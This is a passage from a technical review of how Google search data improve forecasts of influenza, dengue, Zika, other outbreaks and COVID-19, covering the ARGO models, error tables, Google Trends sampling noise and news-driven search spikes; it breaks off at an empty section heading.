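Between December and early January, when ILI usually rises quickly, using the search nowcast made the short-term forecasts worse on average. Using the true figure instead improved them in every week, so the problem was the quality of the nowcast. DBM also treated the nowcast like a published CDC figure, with no allowance for its larger error. Giving it less weight might have limited the harm.

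The nowcast was simpler than ARGO because it used a lasso on 573 search queries with no past ILI. It kept 17 queries on average. Its average RMSE was about 0.5 percentage points, roughly the same as that of persistence in ARGO2's regional tests over the same seasons. A nowcast that combined searches with past counts, as ARGO does, might have come closer to the upper limit, but Osthus and colleagues did not test one.

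### How the gain varies

Dividing each model's RMSE by that of persistence in the same season puts the results of the 2024 rerun of ARGO, ARGO2 and ARGOX on the same scale. The regional and state figures below come from average squared errors.

| Season | National, ARGO | Ten regions, ARGO2 | States, ARGOX |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.99 | 0.82 | – |
| 2011–12 | 0.81 | 0.86 | – |
| 2012–13 | 0.91 | 0.87 | – |
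| 2013–14 | 0.53 | 0.74 | – |
| 2014–15 | 0.53 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| 2015–16 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 2016–17 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.87 |
| 2017–18 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 2018–19 | 0.59 | – | 0.83 |
| 2019–20 | 0.63 | – | 0.85 |

All three models gained most in 2017–18, when ILI changed quickly and persistence did badly. Persistence also did badly in 2012–13, but a surge in searches that winter skewed the models' estimates, so large changes in ILI do not guarantee a gain. Osthus and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a different model, whose search nowcasts helped little in 2012–13 and 2015–16 and more in 2013–14 and 2014–15. How much searches help therefore depends partly on the season, and nobody can know in advance which kind of season is coming.

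The gain was smaller for states than for regions in all four seasons for which both figures are available. Lu and colleagues found that flu-related search activity in Google's data very closely tracked a state's population, so small states give a weaker signal. But their model's improvement over AR52 was only weakly related to search activity and more closely related to how many local doctors used athenahealth. Good health records may matter more than good search data for states. The Latin American results also suggest that searches can't make up for a patchy record of past counts.

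The gain also shrinks as forecasts reach further ahead, as it did for hospital admissions in 2021. In the tests on influenza-like illness (ILI), it was largest for the week whose figure the CDC had not yet published. The first admissions figures now come out two days before the usual ILI report, so a search-based nowcast is useful for less time.

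## Tests on other diseases and new outbreaks

Influenza suits ARGO well because it returns every winter and the United States has long weekly records of it. Researchers have also tried the method on dengue, on outbreaks with only a few months of data, and on COVID-19 cases and deaths. Adding search data reduced the error in most of these tests, but the benchmark was often weak, and in a few places the searches did not help.

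### Dengue

Dengue is a mosquito-borne viral infection that often causes high fever and joint pain. In *Advances in using Internet searches to track dengue*, Yang, Kou and colleagues (2017) estimated the current month's cases in Brazil, Mexico, Thailand, Singapore and Taiwan from official counts up to the previous month and searches up to the current one. ARGO used the latest 12 monthly counts, the count from two years earlier and ten search terms. Including the constant, it had 24 unknowns to estimate from only 24 months of data in each two-year training window.

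Google Correlate returned many terms unrelated to dengue, so the team used the ten queries that Google Trends linked most closely to the word "dengue" in each country. As a benchmark, they used a seasonal autoregressive model without search data, with five lags (1, 2, 3, 12 and 24 months) and no lasso penalty.

Rangarajan, Mody and Marathe (2019) reanalysed the same data in *Forecasting dengue and influenza incidences using a sparse representation of Google trends*. Their sparse model first removes the seasonal pattern, then adds or drops one input at a time depending on how much it improves the fit. They also ran a lasso with the same inputs as ARGO but only two penalties, one for all past counts and one for all searches. The dengue version of ARGO allows a separate penalty for each coefficient.

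The table gives each model's RMSE divided by that of the persistence baseline. The two studies' persistence errors differ by 3–4% in Singapore and Taiwan, so the ratios there are only roughly comparable.

| Place | Seasonal autoregressive | Searches only | ARGO | Lasso, simpler penalties | Sparse model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 0.66 | 0.90 | 0.39 | 0.78 | 0.50 |
| Mexico | 0.79 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
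| Thailand | 0.77 | 1.36 | 0.72 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Singapore | 1.15 | 1.29 | 0.89 | 0.73 | 0.62 |
| Taiwan | 1.85 | 12.21 | 2.18 | 1.91 | 0.40 |

ARGO's RMSE was 40% below the autoregressive model's in Brazil, 23% in Singapore, 14% in Mexico and 8% in Thailand. Searches also helped most in Brazil in the Latin American flu tests. The Singapore figure overstates ARGO's advantage because the autoregressive model did worse than persistence there, and ARGO's RMSE was only 11% below that of persistence. Searches alone did worse than past counts alone in all five places.

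These gains depend on how the penalties are set. With the simpler penalties, the lasso had the same search data as ARGO but did worse than the autoregressive model everywhere except Singapore. Rangarajan and colleagues trained the lasso on four years of data instead of two, but report that the longer window made little difference. The benchmark also had fewer lags than ARGO and no penalty, so even the original 40% does not measure the effect of searches alone.

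ARGO failed in Taiwan, where there had been almost no dengue for years before large outbreaks in 2014 and 2015. There was therefore little data for estimating how strongly searches respond to cases, and the model greatly overestimated the 2015 peak. Google also had only 42% of Taiwan's search market, compared with 84% or more in the other four countries. *Internet-based Surveillance Systems and Infectious Diseases Prediction*, a 2024 review, describes several Chinese dengue models that use searches on Baidu, the local search engine, including one that predicted cases better with the searches than without them.

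Yang and colleagues concluded that ARGO works best where dengue is common and seasonal. The correlation between its estimates and the official counts was highest in Brazil, with a median of 590,000 cases a year, and lowest in Taiwan, with 1,700. They note that Gluskin, Johansson and colleagues (2014), in *Evaluation of Internet-Based Dengue Query Data*, found a similar pattern among Mexican states. But past counts can produce a high correlation, and how much the searches contribute follows case numbers less closely. They contributed more in Singapore, with 5,400 cases a year, than in Mexico, with 48,000.

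The sparse model had a lower RMSE than ARGO in every place except Brazil, but Rangarajan and colleagues did not test it without searches. They added health records only in a separate test on US ILI, where their model's RMSE was 17% below ARGO's for the current week, 34% below it one week ahead, and only 1% below it three weeks ahead. Their results show that the lasso is not always the best way to choose inputs, but they don't show whether the searches are worth including.

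### Zika in Latin America

Dengue had been counted for years, but Zika, another mosquito-borne virus, was new to Latin America when it spread there in 2015 and 2016. In *Forecasting Zika Incidence in the 2016 Latin America Outbreak*, McGough, Brownstein and colleagues (2017) estimated weekly suspected cases in Colombia, Venezuela, Martinique, Honduras and El Salvador. Official counts came out three or more weeks late, so the team estimated cases one, two and three weeks after the latest count. The paper calls these estimates forecasts, but they are nowcasts because they used searches from the target week itself.

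The benchmark was an autoregressive model with up to three lags. For an estimate three weeks after the latest count, only one of those lags was available. ARGO added searches and, in Colombia and Venezuela, the share of Twitter posts that mentioned Zika. The table gives the relative RMSE, the error as a percentage of the true number of cases.

| Country | Past counts, 1 week | Internet data only, 1 week | ARGO, 1 week | Past counts, 3 weeks | Internet data only, 3 weeks | ARGO, 3 weeks |
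|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colombia | 40 | 34 | 30 | 84 | 42 | 44 |
| Venezuela | 69 | 35 | 39 | 260 | 40 | 48 |
| Martinique | 59 | 40 | 43 | 78 | 54 | 74 |
| Honduras | 167 | 54 | 30 | 556 | 65 | 158 |
| El Salvador | 126 | 167 | 113 | 351 | 188 | 116 |

ARGO beat the autoregressive model in all five countries at both horizons. At three weeks, however, forecasts from searches and tweets alone were better than ARGO's in four of the five. A three-week-old count can be misleading in a fast outbreak, and ARGO still gave it some weight.

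The autoregressive benchmark was very poor, with a three-week error in Honduras of more than five times the number of cases. McGough and colleagues had only 9 to 17 weeks of counts to train it on at first, and it usually predicted too many cases. They did not include persistence, which might well have beaten the autoregressive model. The size of ARGO's advantage therefore reflects the difficulty of fitting an autoregressive model to a short record as much as the value of searches. The test periods were also short, from 14 weeks in Honduras to 26 in Colombia.

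The team also tried adding case counts from news reports, which helped little and in the worst case raised the error by 60%. They later found that these reports ran two to three weeks behind the cases. They also note that searches are useful only once people know about a disease. Zika, for example, reached Brazil at least a year before health ministries and the public recognised the epidemic.

### Five emerging outbreaks

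In *Real-time estimation of disease activity in emerging outbreaks using internet search information*, Aiken, McGough and colleagues (2020) extended this work to five outbreaks. They compared a regression on the latest available count, a lasso on searches alone, and a simplified ARGO that used both. They refitted each model every week on all the data so far. The table gives the RMSE in weekly cases for official counts arriving one week late and two weeks late.

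| Outbreak | Past count | Searches only | ARGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow fever, Angola (2016) | 17.6 / 62.7 | 17.7 / 17.6 | 13.2 / 20.4 |
| Zika, Colombia (2015–16) | 644 / 1,177 | 997 / 1,072 | 542 / 823 |
| Ebola, Democratic Republic of the Congo (2018) | 15.25 / 28.1 | 17.0 / 18.1 | 15.25 / 27.4 |
| Pneumonic plague, Madagascar (2017) | 8.5 / 11.7 | 13.6 / 15.4 | 8.0 / 11.9 |
| Cholera, Yemen (2016–17) | 4,225 / 9,157 | 18,532 / 19,487 | 3,973 / 8,497 |

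Searches clearly helped with yellow fever and Zika. With a one-week delay, they lowered the error by 25% for yellow fever and 16% for Zika, and with a two-week delay by 67% and 30%. The 67% is partly due to a bad benchmark, whose error was about twice the average weekly number of yellow fever cases. The gains for plague and cholera were 7% or less, and with a two-week delay ARGO did slightly worse for plague than past counts alone. For Ebola, searches made almost no difference.

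These figures were calculated as if every count were correct once it appeared, which is rarely true in an outbreak. Aiken and colleagues therefore repeated the test with the situation reports that health authorities had released at the time, between 7 and 17 per outbreak. They found that counts typically took two weeks to settle, and they trained the models only on the settled part. For the first week that a report did not cover, ARGO's average error for Zika was 584 cases, against 1,089 for the model that used only the past count. ARGO also did better for yellow fever and plague, but slightly worse for Ebola. For cholera the two models had identical errors, which suggests that the lasso had dropped the only search term. The averages are uncertain, since the Zika figure, for example, comes from seven reports and the standard deviation of its errors was 809.

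The models could also be more accurate than published counts for the latest week, which are often incomplete. For Zika, the published figure for that week was off by 872 cases on average, compared with 334 for ARGO's estimate. Models were also more accurate than the published figures for Ebola and cholera, but a model using only past counts did as well as ARGO in those outbreaks, so the improvement came from ignoring incomplete counts.

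A report on the Madagascar plague from 16 October 2017 showed cases falling sharply, but the final figures showed no such fall. The model that used only searches had not predicted a fall, though it may have been right by chance. Searches for "peste" (French for plague) spiked in mid-October, probably because of news coverage, and over all the reports the model did worse than the past count.

Aiken and colleagues compared search volume with the number of news articles to find out why the forecasts for Ebola and cholera were poor. In both outbreaks, news coverage and searches spiked before most of the cases occurred, which did not happen in the other three. Low internet use, unrest and violence may also have contributed. The forecasts may also have suffered because the models for these two outbreaks had only one search term each, "ebola" and "cholera", while the Zika model had eight. French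 terms for haemorrhagic fever had too few searches to use.

The team also suggests that searches work better for diseases with a short serial interval, the time between one person falling ill and the people they infect falling ill. Dengue does not fit this idea well. Yang and colleagues give its serial interval as about two weeks, much longer than flu's, yet searches appeared to help in four of the five places they studied.

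### COVID-19 deaths and cases

COVID-19 was also a new disease, but the United States published daily counts and had plenty of searches. Ma and Yang forecast deaths one to four weeks ahead with 23 search terms, past deaths and confirmed cases. They compared their model with the same model without searches, which is a fairer comparison than the outbreak studies made. The table shows the RMSE for national weekly deaths from July 2020 to March 2022. The last column gives the reduction reported in Ma and Yang's preprint, whose test ended in October 2021.

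| Weeks ahead | Without searches | ARGO | Reduction | Reduction in preprint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,798 | 1,780 | 1% | 12% |
| 2 | 2,393 | 2,183 | 9% | 25% |
| 3 | 3,216 | 2,906 | 10% | 23% |
| 4 | 4,612 | 3,610 | 22% | 16% |

In the published version, the gain in forecasting deaths grows with the horizon, whereas in the test by Wang and colleagues on hospital admissions it shrank from 27% at one week to 11% at two. The difference makes sense because searches lead deaths by much more time than they lead admissions.

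The benchmark's total squared error at two weeks fell from about 590 million over the preprint's 67 weeks to about 504 million over the published version's 88 weeks, which include those 67. Adding weeks cannot lower a total of squared errors, so the benchmark's forecasts for the earlier weeks must have changed. The cause is probably a different fit of the benchmark, because five more months of data should not have improved its earlier forecasts, and a revision of the death counts would probably have produced a similar inconsistency in persistence. The better-fitted benchmark, which does not use searches, removed much of the apparent gain.

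Ma and Yang also tested whether hospital admissions could replace the searches. A model with past deaths, cases and admissions was less accurate at every horizon than one with past deaths, cases and searches. Admissions lost their value faster than searches as the horizon grew, perhaps because the lag between admission and death is short. This is good evidence that searches contain some information about deaths that official data lack. *Tracking COVID-19 using online search* (2021), which covered several countries and used a different type of model, also reported that searches improved autoregressive forecasts of deaths 7 and 14 days ahead.

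At the state level, the plain ARGO model had a higher RMSE than persistence one, two and four weeks ahead (99.6 against 95.0 deaths at one week). A combined model, which uses whichever of three ARGO variants did best over the previous 15 weeks, beat persistence by 11% at one week and 23% at three. Ma and Yang did not compare it with a state model that left out search data, so the gain could come from combining models or sharing data between states rather than from the searches.

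The national forecasts were also less accurate than those of the COVID-19 Forecast Hub's ensemble. In the preprint, ARGO's RMSE was 1,749 against the ensemble's 1,389 one week ahead, and 4,124 against 2,432 four weeks ahead. This comparison is more believable than the one for admissions because Ma and Yang used the *New York Times*' counts, which the newspaper did not revise afterwards. The model's inputs were therefore close to the figures that forecasters had at the time.

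*Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States* (Ma, Ning and Yang, 2023) added confirmed cases as a target and forecast COVID-19 and influenza-like illness (ILI) together. The two have similar symptoms and often rise at similar times, so each state's COVID-19 forecast also used ILI in neighbouring states, and its ILI forecast also used COVID-19 cases in those states. Each week, the method used either this joint model or the earlier single-disease one, depending on their recent errors.

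The table gives the average RMSE across states from July 2020 to August 2022.

| Target | Horizon | Persistence | Single-disease model | Joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 cases | 1 week | 9,357 | 7,991 | 7,843 |
| COVID-19 cases | 2 weeks | 15,619 | 14,351 | 13,573 |
| COVID-19 cases | 4 weeks | 23,727 | 25,196 | 24,634 |
| COVID-19 deaths | 1 week | 89.5 | 91.7 | 79.1 |
| COVID-19 deaths | 2 weeks | 102.9 | 99.3 | 96.9 |
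| COVID-19 deaths | 4 weeks | 148.4 | 154.0 | 146.8 |
| ILI (% of visits) | 1 week | 0.273 | 0.260 | 0.205 |
| ILI (% of visits) | 2 weeks | 0.413 | 0.291 | 0.278 |

For cases, the joint model beat persistence by 16% at one week, had no real advantage at three weeks and did worse at four. Ma and colleagues explain that most search terms run less than two weeks ahead of cases, so their signal fades beyond that. The single-disease model already used searches, so the difference between it and the joint model measures the value of the other disease's data. How much searches add to the state forecasts is unknown, because the only models without them were persistence and an ILI model that did worse than persistence.

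### Searches for lost taste and smell

Asseo, Fierro and colleagues (2020) compared Google searches for loss of taste and smell with new COVID-19 cases in Italy and the United States from March to August 2020, using searches for hearing loss and sight loss as controls. In *Tracking COVID-19 using taste and smell loss Google searches*, they concluded that these searches were not a promising way to track the disease, though they had seemed so because the symptom is unusual.

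In some weeks, smell-loss searches correlated very strongly with new cases. The correlation was 0.97 across Italian regions in the week of 11–17 March and 0.74 across US states in the first week of April. In other weeks it was weak or too uncertain to interpret. Correlations calculated over 31-day windows faded over time in Italy and swung widely in the United States, where the searches missed the second wave that peaked in July. News coverage probably contributed. The correlation between smell-loss searches and digital news stories was 0.50 in the United States but only 0.17 in Italy, where people began searching before the news reports appeared.

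This is a serious problem for forecasts that use these searches alone, but Asseo and colleagues did not test a model that, like ARGO, combines them with past counts. Case numbers in 2020 were also affected by changes in testing. Hospitalisations and deaths depend less on who gets a test, which may be why *Longitudinal Association of COVID-19 Hospitalization and Death with Online Search* found that their link with these searches was more stable.

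Searches for a distinctive symptom do not always track cases more closely than searches for other symptoms. In *Predicting COVID-19 Incidence Using Anosmia and Other COVID-19 Symptomatology* (2020), searches for smell loss had a correlation of 0.52 with daily cases, while searches for other symptoms reached 0.74.

### Conditions that seem to matter

The next table compares outbreaks on five conditions that could explain why searches help in some and not in others. The second column gives the change in RMSE from adding searches to the study's autoregressive model, so a negative number is an improvement. The figures for the five emerging outbreaks cover delays of one and two weeks, and those for US deaths cover forecasts one and four weeks ahead. The symptoms are general medical descriptions, because none of these studies scored how distinctive the symptoms are.

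| Outbreak | Change in RMSE | Internet use | Past record | Main symptoms | Media attention | Reporting delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dengue, Brazil | −40% | 50% of people | 24 months per fit | Fever, joint pain | Not measured | 1 month |
| Dengue, Taiwan | +18% | 76%, but few use Google | 24 months, often almost no cases | Fever, joint pain | Sudden interest in 2014 and 2015 | 1 month |
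| Zika, Colombia | −16% / −30% | Not reported | 48 weeks in all | Rash, mild fever | No early spike | 2 weeks |
| Yellow fever, Angola | −25% / −67% | Low | 30 weeks in all | Fever, sometimes jaundice | No early spike | 2 weeks |
| Plague, Madagascar | −6% / +2% | Low | 17 weeks in all | Fever, cough | Spike in mid-October | 2 weeks |
| Ebola, DR Congo | 0% / −2% | Low | 35 weeks in all | Fever, vomiting, sometimes bleeding | Early spike | 2 weeks |
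| Cholera, Yemen | −6% / −7% | Low | 56 weeks in all | Severe watery diarrhoea | Early spike | 2 weeks |
| COVID-19 deaths, US | −1% / −22% | High | 56 days per fit | Fever, cough, loss of smell | Heavy | None assumed |

Researchers have directly tested only the reporting delay, by changing it while keeping the outbreak and the models the same. In Aiken and colleagues' study, a longer delay made searches much more useful for yellow fever and Zika, but not for plague, Ebola or cholera. In McGough and colleagues' study, ARGO's advantage in RMSE grew between one and three weeks in four of the five countries. In the fifth, Martinique, ARGO's RMSE was slightly higher than the autoregressive model's at three weeks. Searches can therefore help more when reports are delayed, but only if search activity follows the disease.

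The evidence on media attention is indirect. Aiken and colleagues compared charts of news, searches and cases, and Asseo and colleagues calculated correlations. Neither team added news volume to a forecasting model to see whether it corrected the errors.

The role of internet use is inferred from only a few countries. In the dengue study, the gain over the autoregressive model was larger in Brazil and Singapore than in Mexico and Thailand, where internet use was lower. But if Singapore's gain is measured against persistence, it is smaller than Mexico's. Searches also helped with yellow fever in Angola, even though internet use there is low.

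The effect of the past record's length is also hard to separate from other factors. A short record weakens the autoregressive benchmark, which makes the searches look more useful by comparison, but it also leaves less data for learning how searches relate to the counts. A long record can cause errors too, as in the 2009 flu pandemic, when years of past counts made ARGO's estimates too low. A proper test would shorten the record of a single disease step by step and refit the models with and without searches each time.

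The idea that searches track a disease better when its symptoms are distinctive goes back at least to *Prediction of Dengue Incidence Using Search Query Surveillance* (2011), which suggested that flu might be one of the harder diseases to track because its symptoms resemble those of many other infections. Searches have since helped more with flu than with cholera or Ebola, which doesn't fit a simple version of this idea, although the flu models also had far better data.

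## Studies of the search data itself

Google's search volumes are estimates that change with Google's sampling, the news and the way Google collects its data. Several groups have measured these changes, which were not examined in the tests described so far. Their results help explain why searches improve some forecasts a lot and others hardly at all.

### How Google Trends makes its numbers

Google explains in its *FAQ about Google Trends data* that Google Trends uses a sample of searches, because processing the billions made each day would take too long. It ignores repeated searches by the same person over a short period and scales each term's share of all searches from 0 to 100. It reports 0 for terms with very few searches, so a 0 does not necessarily mean that nobody searched for the term. Google also adds a little random noise to protect privacy, and this noise affects terms with few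 searches the most.

As an example with invented numbers, suppose Google samples 1% of all searches. In a large state, people search for a term 100,000 times in its peak week and 50,000 times this week. In a small state, they search 2,000 times and 1,000 times. Both states should have a value of 50 this week. The sample will contain about 500 of this week's searches in the large state but only about 10 in the small one. Such a count typically varies by about its square root, which is 22 for the large state and 3 for the small one. The table shows three possible downloads, with the expected counts on Monday and counts about one standard deviation away on the other days.

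| Download | Large state, sampled searches (this week / peak) | Value | Small state, sampled searches (this week / peak) | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 500 / 1,000 | 50 | 10 / 20 | 50 |
| Tuesday | 522 / 968 | 54 | 13 / 16 | 81 |
| Wednesday | 478 / 1,032 | 46 | 7 / 24 | 29 |

A small state can seem close to its peak on Tuesday and far below it on Wednesday only because the sample changed. An error in the peak week also shifts every other value, because Google scales them all to the peak. In a quiet summer week with 100 searches, the sample would contain about one of them, and Google would probably report 0.

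The website also rescales the data at every request. If searches next week reach twice last winter's peak, the value for that peak drops from 100 to 50. A forecaster therefore has to download the whole series again each week instead of adding the newest value to an old file.

Google (2025) announced a partial solution in *Introducing the Google Trends API (alpha)*. The API lets programs request data on the same scale each time and covers the last 1,800 days, which is long enough for ARGO's two-year training window. However, the data stop two days before the request. Five of the eleven search terms in the hospital admissions model have a best lag of only 4 days, so this delay would halve their lead. As of August 2026, Google still limited access to selected testers.

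### Differences between downloads

Djorno, Santillana and Yang (2025) explain in *Restoring the Forecasting Power of Google Trends with Statistical Preprocessing* that Google stores the result of a request for 24 hours and draws a new sample at midnight UTC, so repeated downloads match only if they are made on the same day. In *The Proper Use of Google Trends in Forecasting Models*, Medeiros and Pires (2021) compared samples for two economics topics in the United States and Brazil. They found that the correlation between two samples of the same series could be as low as 0.496, and that samples differed more for less common searches.

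Yang and colleagues tested in 2015 how much this affects ARGO. They downloaded the same search terms on 25 different days in April 2015 and ran the model on each version for the weeks from 28 September 2014 to 29 March 2015. The table gives the average RMSE across the 25 versions, in percentage points of doctor visits, and its standard deviation. (The published table seems to have the RMSE and MAE columns swapped, because it lists an RMSE below the MAE for every model, which is mathematically impossible. The figures here are the larger ones.)

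| Model | Average RMSE | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| ARGO | 0.304 | 0.017 |
| Google Flu Trends | 0.366 | 0 |
| Earlier model that reweights search terms | 0.398 | 0.049 |
| AR3 | 0.492 | 0 |

AR3 uses no searches, and Google Flu Trends ran on Google's internal data, so neither model's results changed between downloads. ARGO's error varied by about 6% of its average, which in absolute terms was a third as much as the earlier model's error varied. Yang and colleagues attribute this stability to the past counts. ARGO would still have been much more accurate than AR3 with a download three standard deviations worse than average, so sampling noise cannot explain its national results.

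Lower-quality search data seemed to reduce ARGO's accuracy, however. ARGO's RMSE was 38% below AR3's in this test, compared with 53% in the main test of the 2014–15 season, which mostly used Google Correlate data. The comparison is approximate because the main test ran seven weeks longer. The 25 downloads also came from a single month and covered national searches for flu, which are common, so they are weak evidence about small states or changes over several years.

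Averaging 25 downloads would reduce the sampling error to about a fifth of its size, but collecting them takes 25 days. On the day of the forecast, there is only one sample of the latest searches, which matter most.

### Changes in how Google collects searches

In July 2022, Google told users of its Health Trends API, a restricted service for researchers, that it had switched to a more comprehensive sample for all data from 1 January 2022. *Infodemiologists Beware* (Myburgh, 2022) compares weekly figures for 421 topics in 30 countries, downloaded a month earlier, with the same figures downloaded after the change. The median correlation between the two versions was about 0.96 for each year from 2019 to 2021, but 0.26 for the first five months of 2022, when the new values were mostly higher. Five months contain less seasonal movement than a full year, which can lower the correlation, but this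 is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

The public website also has notices of changes to data collection in 2011, 2016 and 2022. A jump in January 2022 would have stayed in the training data of a model with a 104-week window until the end of 2023, and until then part of Google's change would have appeared in the model's estimates as a change in flu. The jump would have left the admissions model's 56-day window after eight weeks.

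A more recent change affected past values too. Djorno and colleagues repeatedly downloaded search data for the same 161 flu terms in 52 places in early 2024. Zeros made up 64% of the values on 11 February, 84% two weeks later and 87% on 21 April. Two extra weeks cannot add that many zeros to a series that goes back to 2004, so Google must have replaced many old values with zeros. The same state-level study can therefore give different results depending on when the researchers downloaded their data.

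### Cleaning the data before the forecast

Djorno and colleagues designed a five-step procedure to deal with zeros, noise and long-term trends in search data before the data enter a model. They started with about 500 terms for each state and for the country as a whole, 28,580 series in all.

1. Sort the series by their share of zeros. They kept 814 series with at most 30% zeros, discarded those with more than 99%, and set aside 8,841 in between.
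2. Group the series in between. Hierarchical clustering starts with every term in its own group and repeatedly merges the groups whose series move together most closely. It produced 341 groups, with an average of 26 terms each. Google Trends then gave one combined volume per group, through a "+" operator that means "or".
3. Smooth the noisy series. For each week, they fitted a smooth curve to a window of past values only and used its last point.
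4. Remove long-term trends. A statistical test showed whether each series varied around a fixed level, a straight line or a curve. They subtracted the line or curve, or used week-to-week changes if none of these fitted.
5. Select the inputs. They kept the series with the highest correlations with flu admissions in the training period, at most 35 per place, and dropped one of any pair with a correlation above 0.90.

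Step 2 works because Google combines the searches before it hides small volumes. Suppose Google hid every count below 10, and three terms had 5 searches each. Adding the three downloads would give 0, but a combined request would give 15. In Tennessee, the series for "cold virus", "high fever" and "symptoms of pneumonia" were 96%, 63% and 86% zeros. Adding the three series left 60% zeros, while the combined request left 40%.

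The curve in step 3 is a smoothing spline, which minimises

$$\sum_t (x_t - f_t)^2 + \lambda \int (f''_t)^2\,dt$$

Here $x_t$ is the search volume and $f_t$ the smooth curve. The second term penalises bending, so a larger $\lambda$ gives a smoother curve but also flattens real peaks. Djorno and colleagues chose the $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 2 that best predicted the next week's volume. They avoided moving averages, which delay peaks, and methods that use later data, which a live forecaster would not have.

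They then forecast US flu admissions one week ahead from 17 October 2022 to 27 April 2024, using an ARIMAX model with a 104-week window:

$$\Delta y_t = \mu + \phi\,\Delta y_{t-1} + \theta\,\varepsilon_{t-1} + \sum_k \beta_k x_{k,t} + \varepsilon_t$$

$\Delta y_t$ is the change in admissions since the previous week, $x_{k,t}$ are the search inputs and $\varepsilon_t$ is the error. They compared this model with the same model without searches and reported mean squared errors. The table gives the square roots, so a value of 0.65 means an RMSE 35% lower than without searches.

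| Search data | National | States |
|---|---|---|
| Raw | 1.24 | 1.10 |
| Grouped | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| Grouped and smoothed | 0.67 | 0.89 |
| Grouped, smoothed and detrended | 0.65 | 0.87 |

Adding raw search data generally made the forecasts worse, and improved them in only four places. Cleaned search data improved the forecasts in 88% of the states. Grouping accounted for most of the national gain. In the states, where the data are noisier, smoothing mattered as much as grouping.

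This is good evidence that cleaning matters, but it does not show that raw data are useless for ARGO. The ARIMAX model has no penalty on its coefficients, so with up to 35 search inputs and 104 weeks of data it can easily fit noise. A lasso would probably have dropped many of the raw inputs. The test is also easier than ARGO's two-week forecast because the model uses searches from the same week as the admissions it predicts, which is called a nowcast in work on influenza-like illness.

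The size of the gain is also uncertain. A paired test on all the state errors gave a p-value of about 3 in a million, but it treated 4,080 weekly errors as independent even though the states went through the same two flu seasons. For the national forecasts, the same test showed no significant difference (p = 0.37), but a second test designed for comparing forecasts gave p = 0.044. With only 80 weeks of data, a few large misses could account for much of the national gain. The benchmark was a plain ARIMA model on unlogged counts. Felix and colleagues' ARIMAX model, which used logarithms and the national average of admissions, would have been harder to beat.

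### What the repairs in the admissions model cost

The 2022 admissions model corrects the search data more simply, with an outlier filter, a seven-day average and national search volumes for every state. Each step makes the data more stable but removes some information.

The filter used by Wang and colleagues can be very strict after a quiet week, because its limit is three standard deviations from the past week's average. If the last seven values were 18, 20, 21, 19, 22, 20 and 20, the average is 20 and the standard deviation 1.3, so the filter would remove any value above about 24, including a real one-day rise of 25%. What happens next depends on whether the next day's window includes the original value or the corrected one, which Wang and colleagues do not specify in their main text. With the original value, the limit widens and the rise gets through a day late. With the corrected value,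 the limit stays tight and the filter could keep removing a real surge for several days.

Averaging over seven days evens out the difference between weekdays and weekends. It also reduces independent daily errors by a factor of about 2.6, the square root of seven, but delays the signal by about three days.

National volumes avoid the small-state problem in the example above because they contain few zeros and little sampling noise. But an error in them affects all 51 state and district forecasts at once. If a television report makes people across the country search for "loss of smell", every state whose model gives weight to that term will get a higher forecast, whether or not it has an outbreak. State searches would be noisier, but more of their errors would be confined to one state.

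### Searches driven by news

Loss of smell gives researchers a rare chance to separate the effects of illness and news on searches, because few people knew it was a symptom of COVID-19 before 16 March 2020. That day, the virologist Hendrik Streeck described it in an interview with the German newspaper *Frankfurter Allgemeine Zeitung*, and media worldwide picked it up. Sousa-Pinto, Anto and colleagues (2020), in *Assessment of the Impact of Media Coverage on COVID-19–Related Google Trends Data*, found that searches for anosmia, the medical term for loss of smell, started to rise that week or the next in 15 of 17 countries, although these countries were at very different stages of the epidemic.

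They also looked at the days before the interview. The table gives the correlation between daily cases and searches for loss of smell and taste, from each country's first case to 15 March.

| Country | Cases per million by 15 March | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 411 | 0.80 |
| Spain | 170 | 0.57 |
| France | 81 | 0.55 |
| Germany | 58 | −0.01 |
| Portugal | 24 | −0.31 |
| United Kingdom | 21 | 0.74 |
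| United States | 11 | −0.08 |
| Brazil | 1 | −0.01 |

Where many people were ill, searches mostly tracked cases before the news broke, so they contained information about the disease. The United Kingdom is an exception, with a strong correlation despite few cases. However, the series are short, and cases and searches were both growing, which alone can produce a high correlation.

*Tracking COVID-19 using online search* estimated the size of the news effect. It combined searches for symptoms into one score for each of eight countries, then used the share of news coverage about COVID-19 to remove the part that news could explain. This lowered the scores by an average of 16.4% in the two weeks before and after their peaks, when hospitals most need a good forecast, but by only 3.3% at other times.

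*Need of care in interpreting Google Trends-based COVID-19 infodemiological study results* applied a Granger test, which checks whether one series helps to predict another, to data from Japan. Searches for "loss of smell" and "sense of smell" predicted the share of positive COVID-19 tests, but no longer did so significantly after an adjustment for news coverage (p = 0.26 and 0.38). The searches may still have had value, because news coverage rises when cases rise, so adjusting for it can also remove some of the real signal.

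A forecaster doesn't need to know why people search, as long as the relationship between searches and admissions stays the same. News makes that relationship unstable because coverage depends on how new a story is. The first report of a symptom can cause a huge rise in searches, while a later wave with many more patients may cause only a small one, and ARGO cannot distinguish these situations.

### Terms that change their meaning

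Two of the eleven search terms in the admissions model are "coronavirus vaccine" and "covid-19 vaccine". Wang and colleagues chose them using data from late 2020, when hardly anyone could get a vaccine. In 2021, people also searched for these terms to find appointments, and many of those searches probably came from healthy people. Searches that had signalled rising admissions could then increase while admissions fell.

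Wang and colleagues found that the coefficients of the search terms changed over time, as one would expect if the terms' meaning shifted. But their removal test dropped all eleven terms together, so it cannot show whether the two vaccine terms helped or hurt the forecasts.

Google can also change what people search for by changing its own pages. Yang and colleagues warned in 2015 that sudden changes to the search engine or to how it displays health information would affect ARGO's accuracy.

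AI features are the latest change of this kind. Google now filters out the internal searches made by its AI Mode and AI Overviews, so they do not inflate search volumes. Google Trends does not include questions put to separate chatbots such as ChatGPT. If more people with symptoms ask a chatbot instead of searching, the volumes will fall without any change in illness. Djorno and colleagues' test ended in April 2024, so it does not measure any later shift. Their detrending would not necessarily correct for one either, because they estimated the trends only on data up to October 2022.

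### How far refitting corrects the drift

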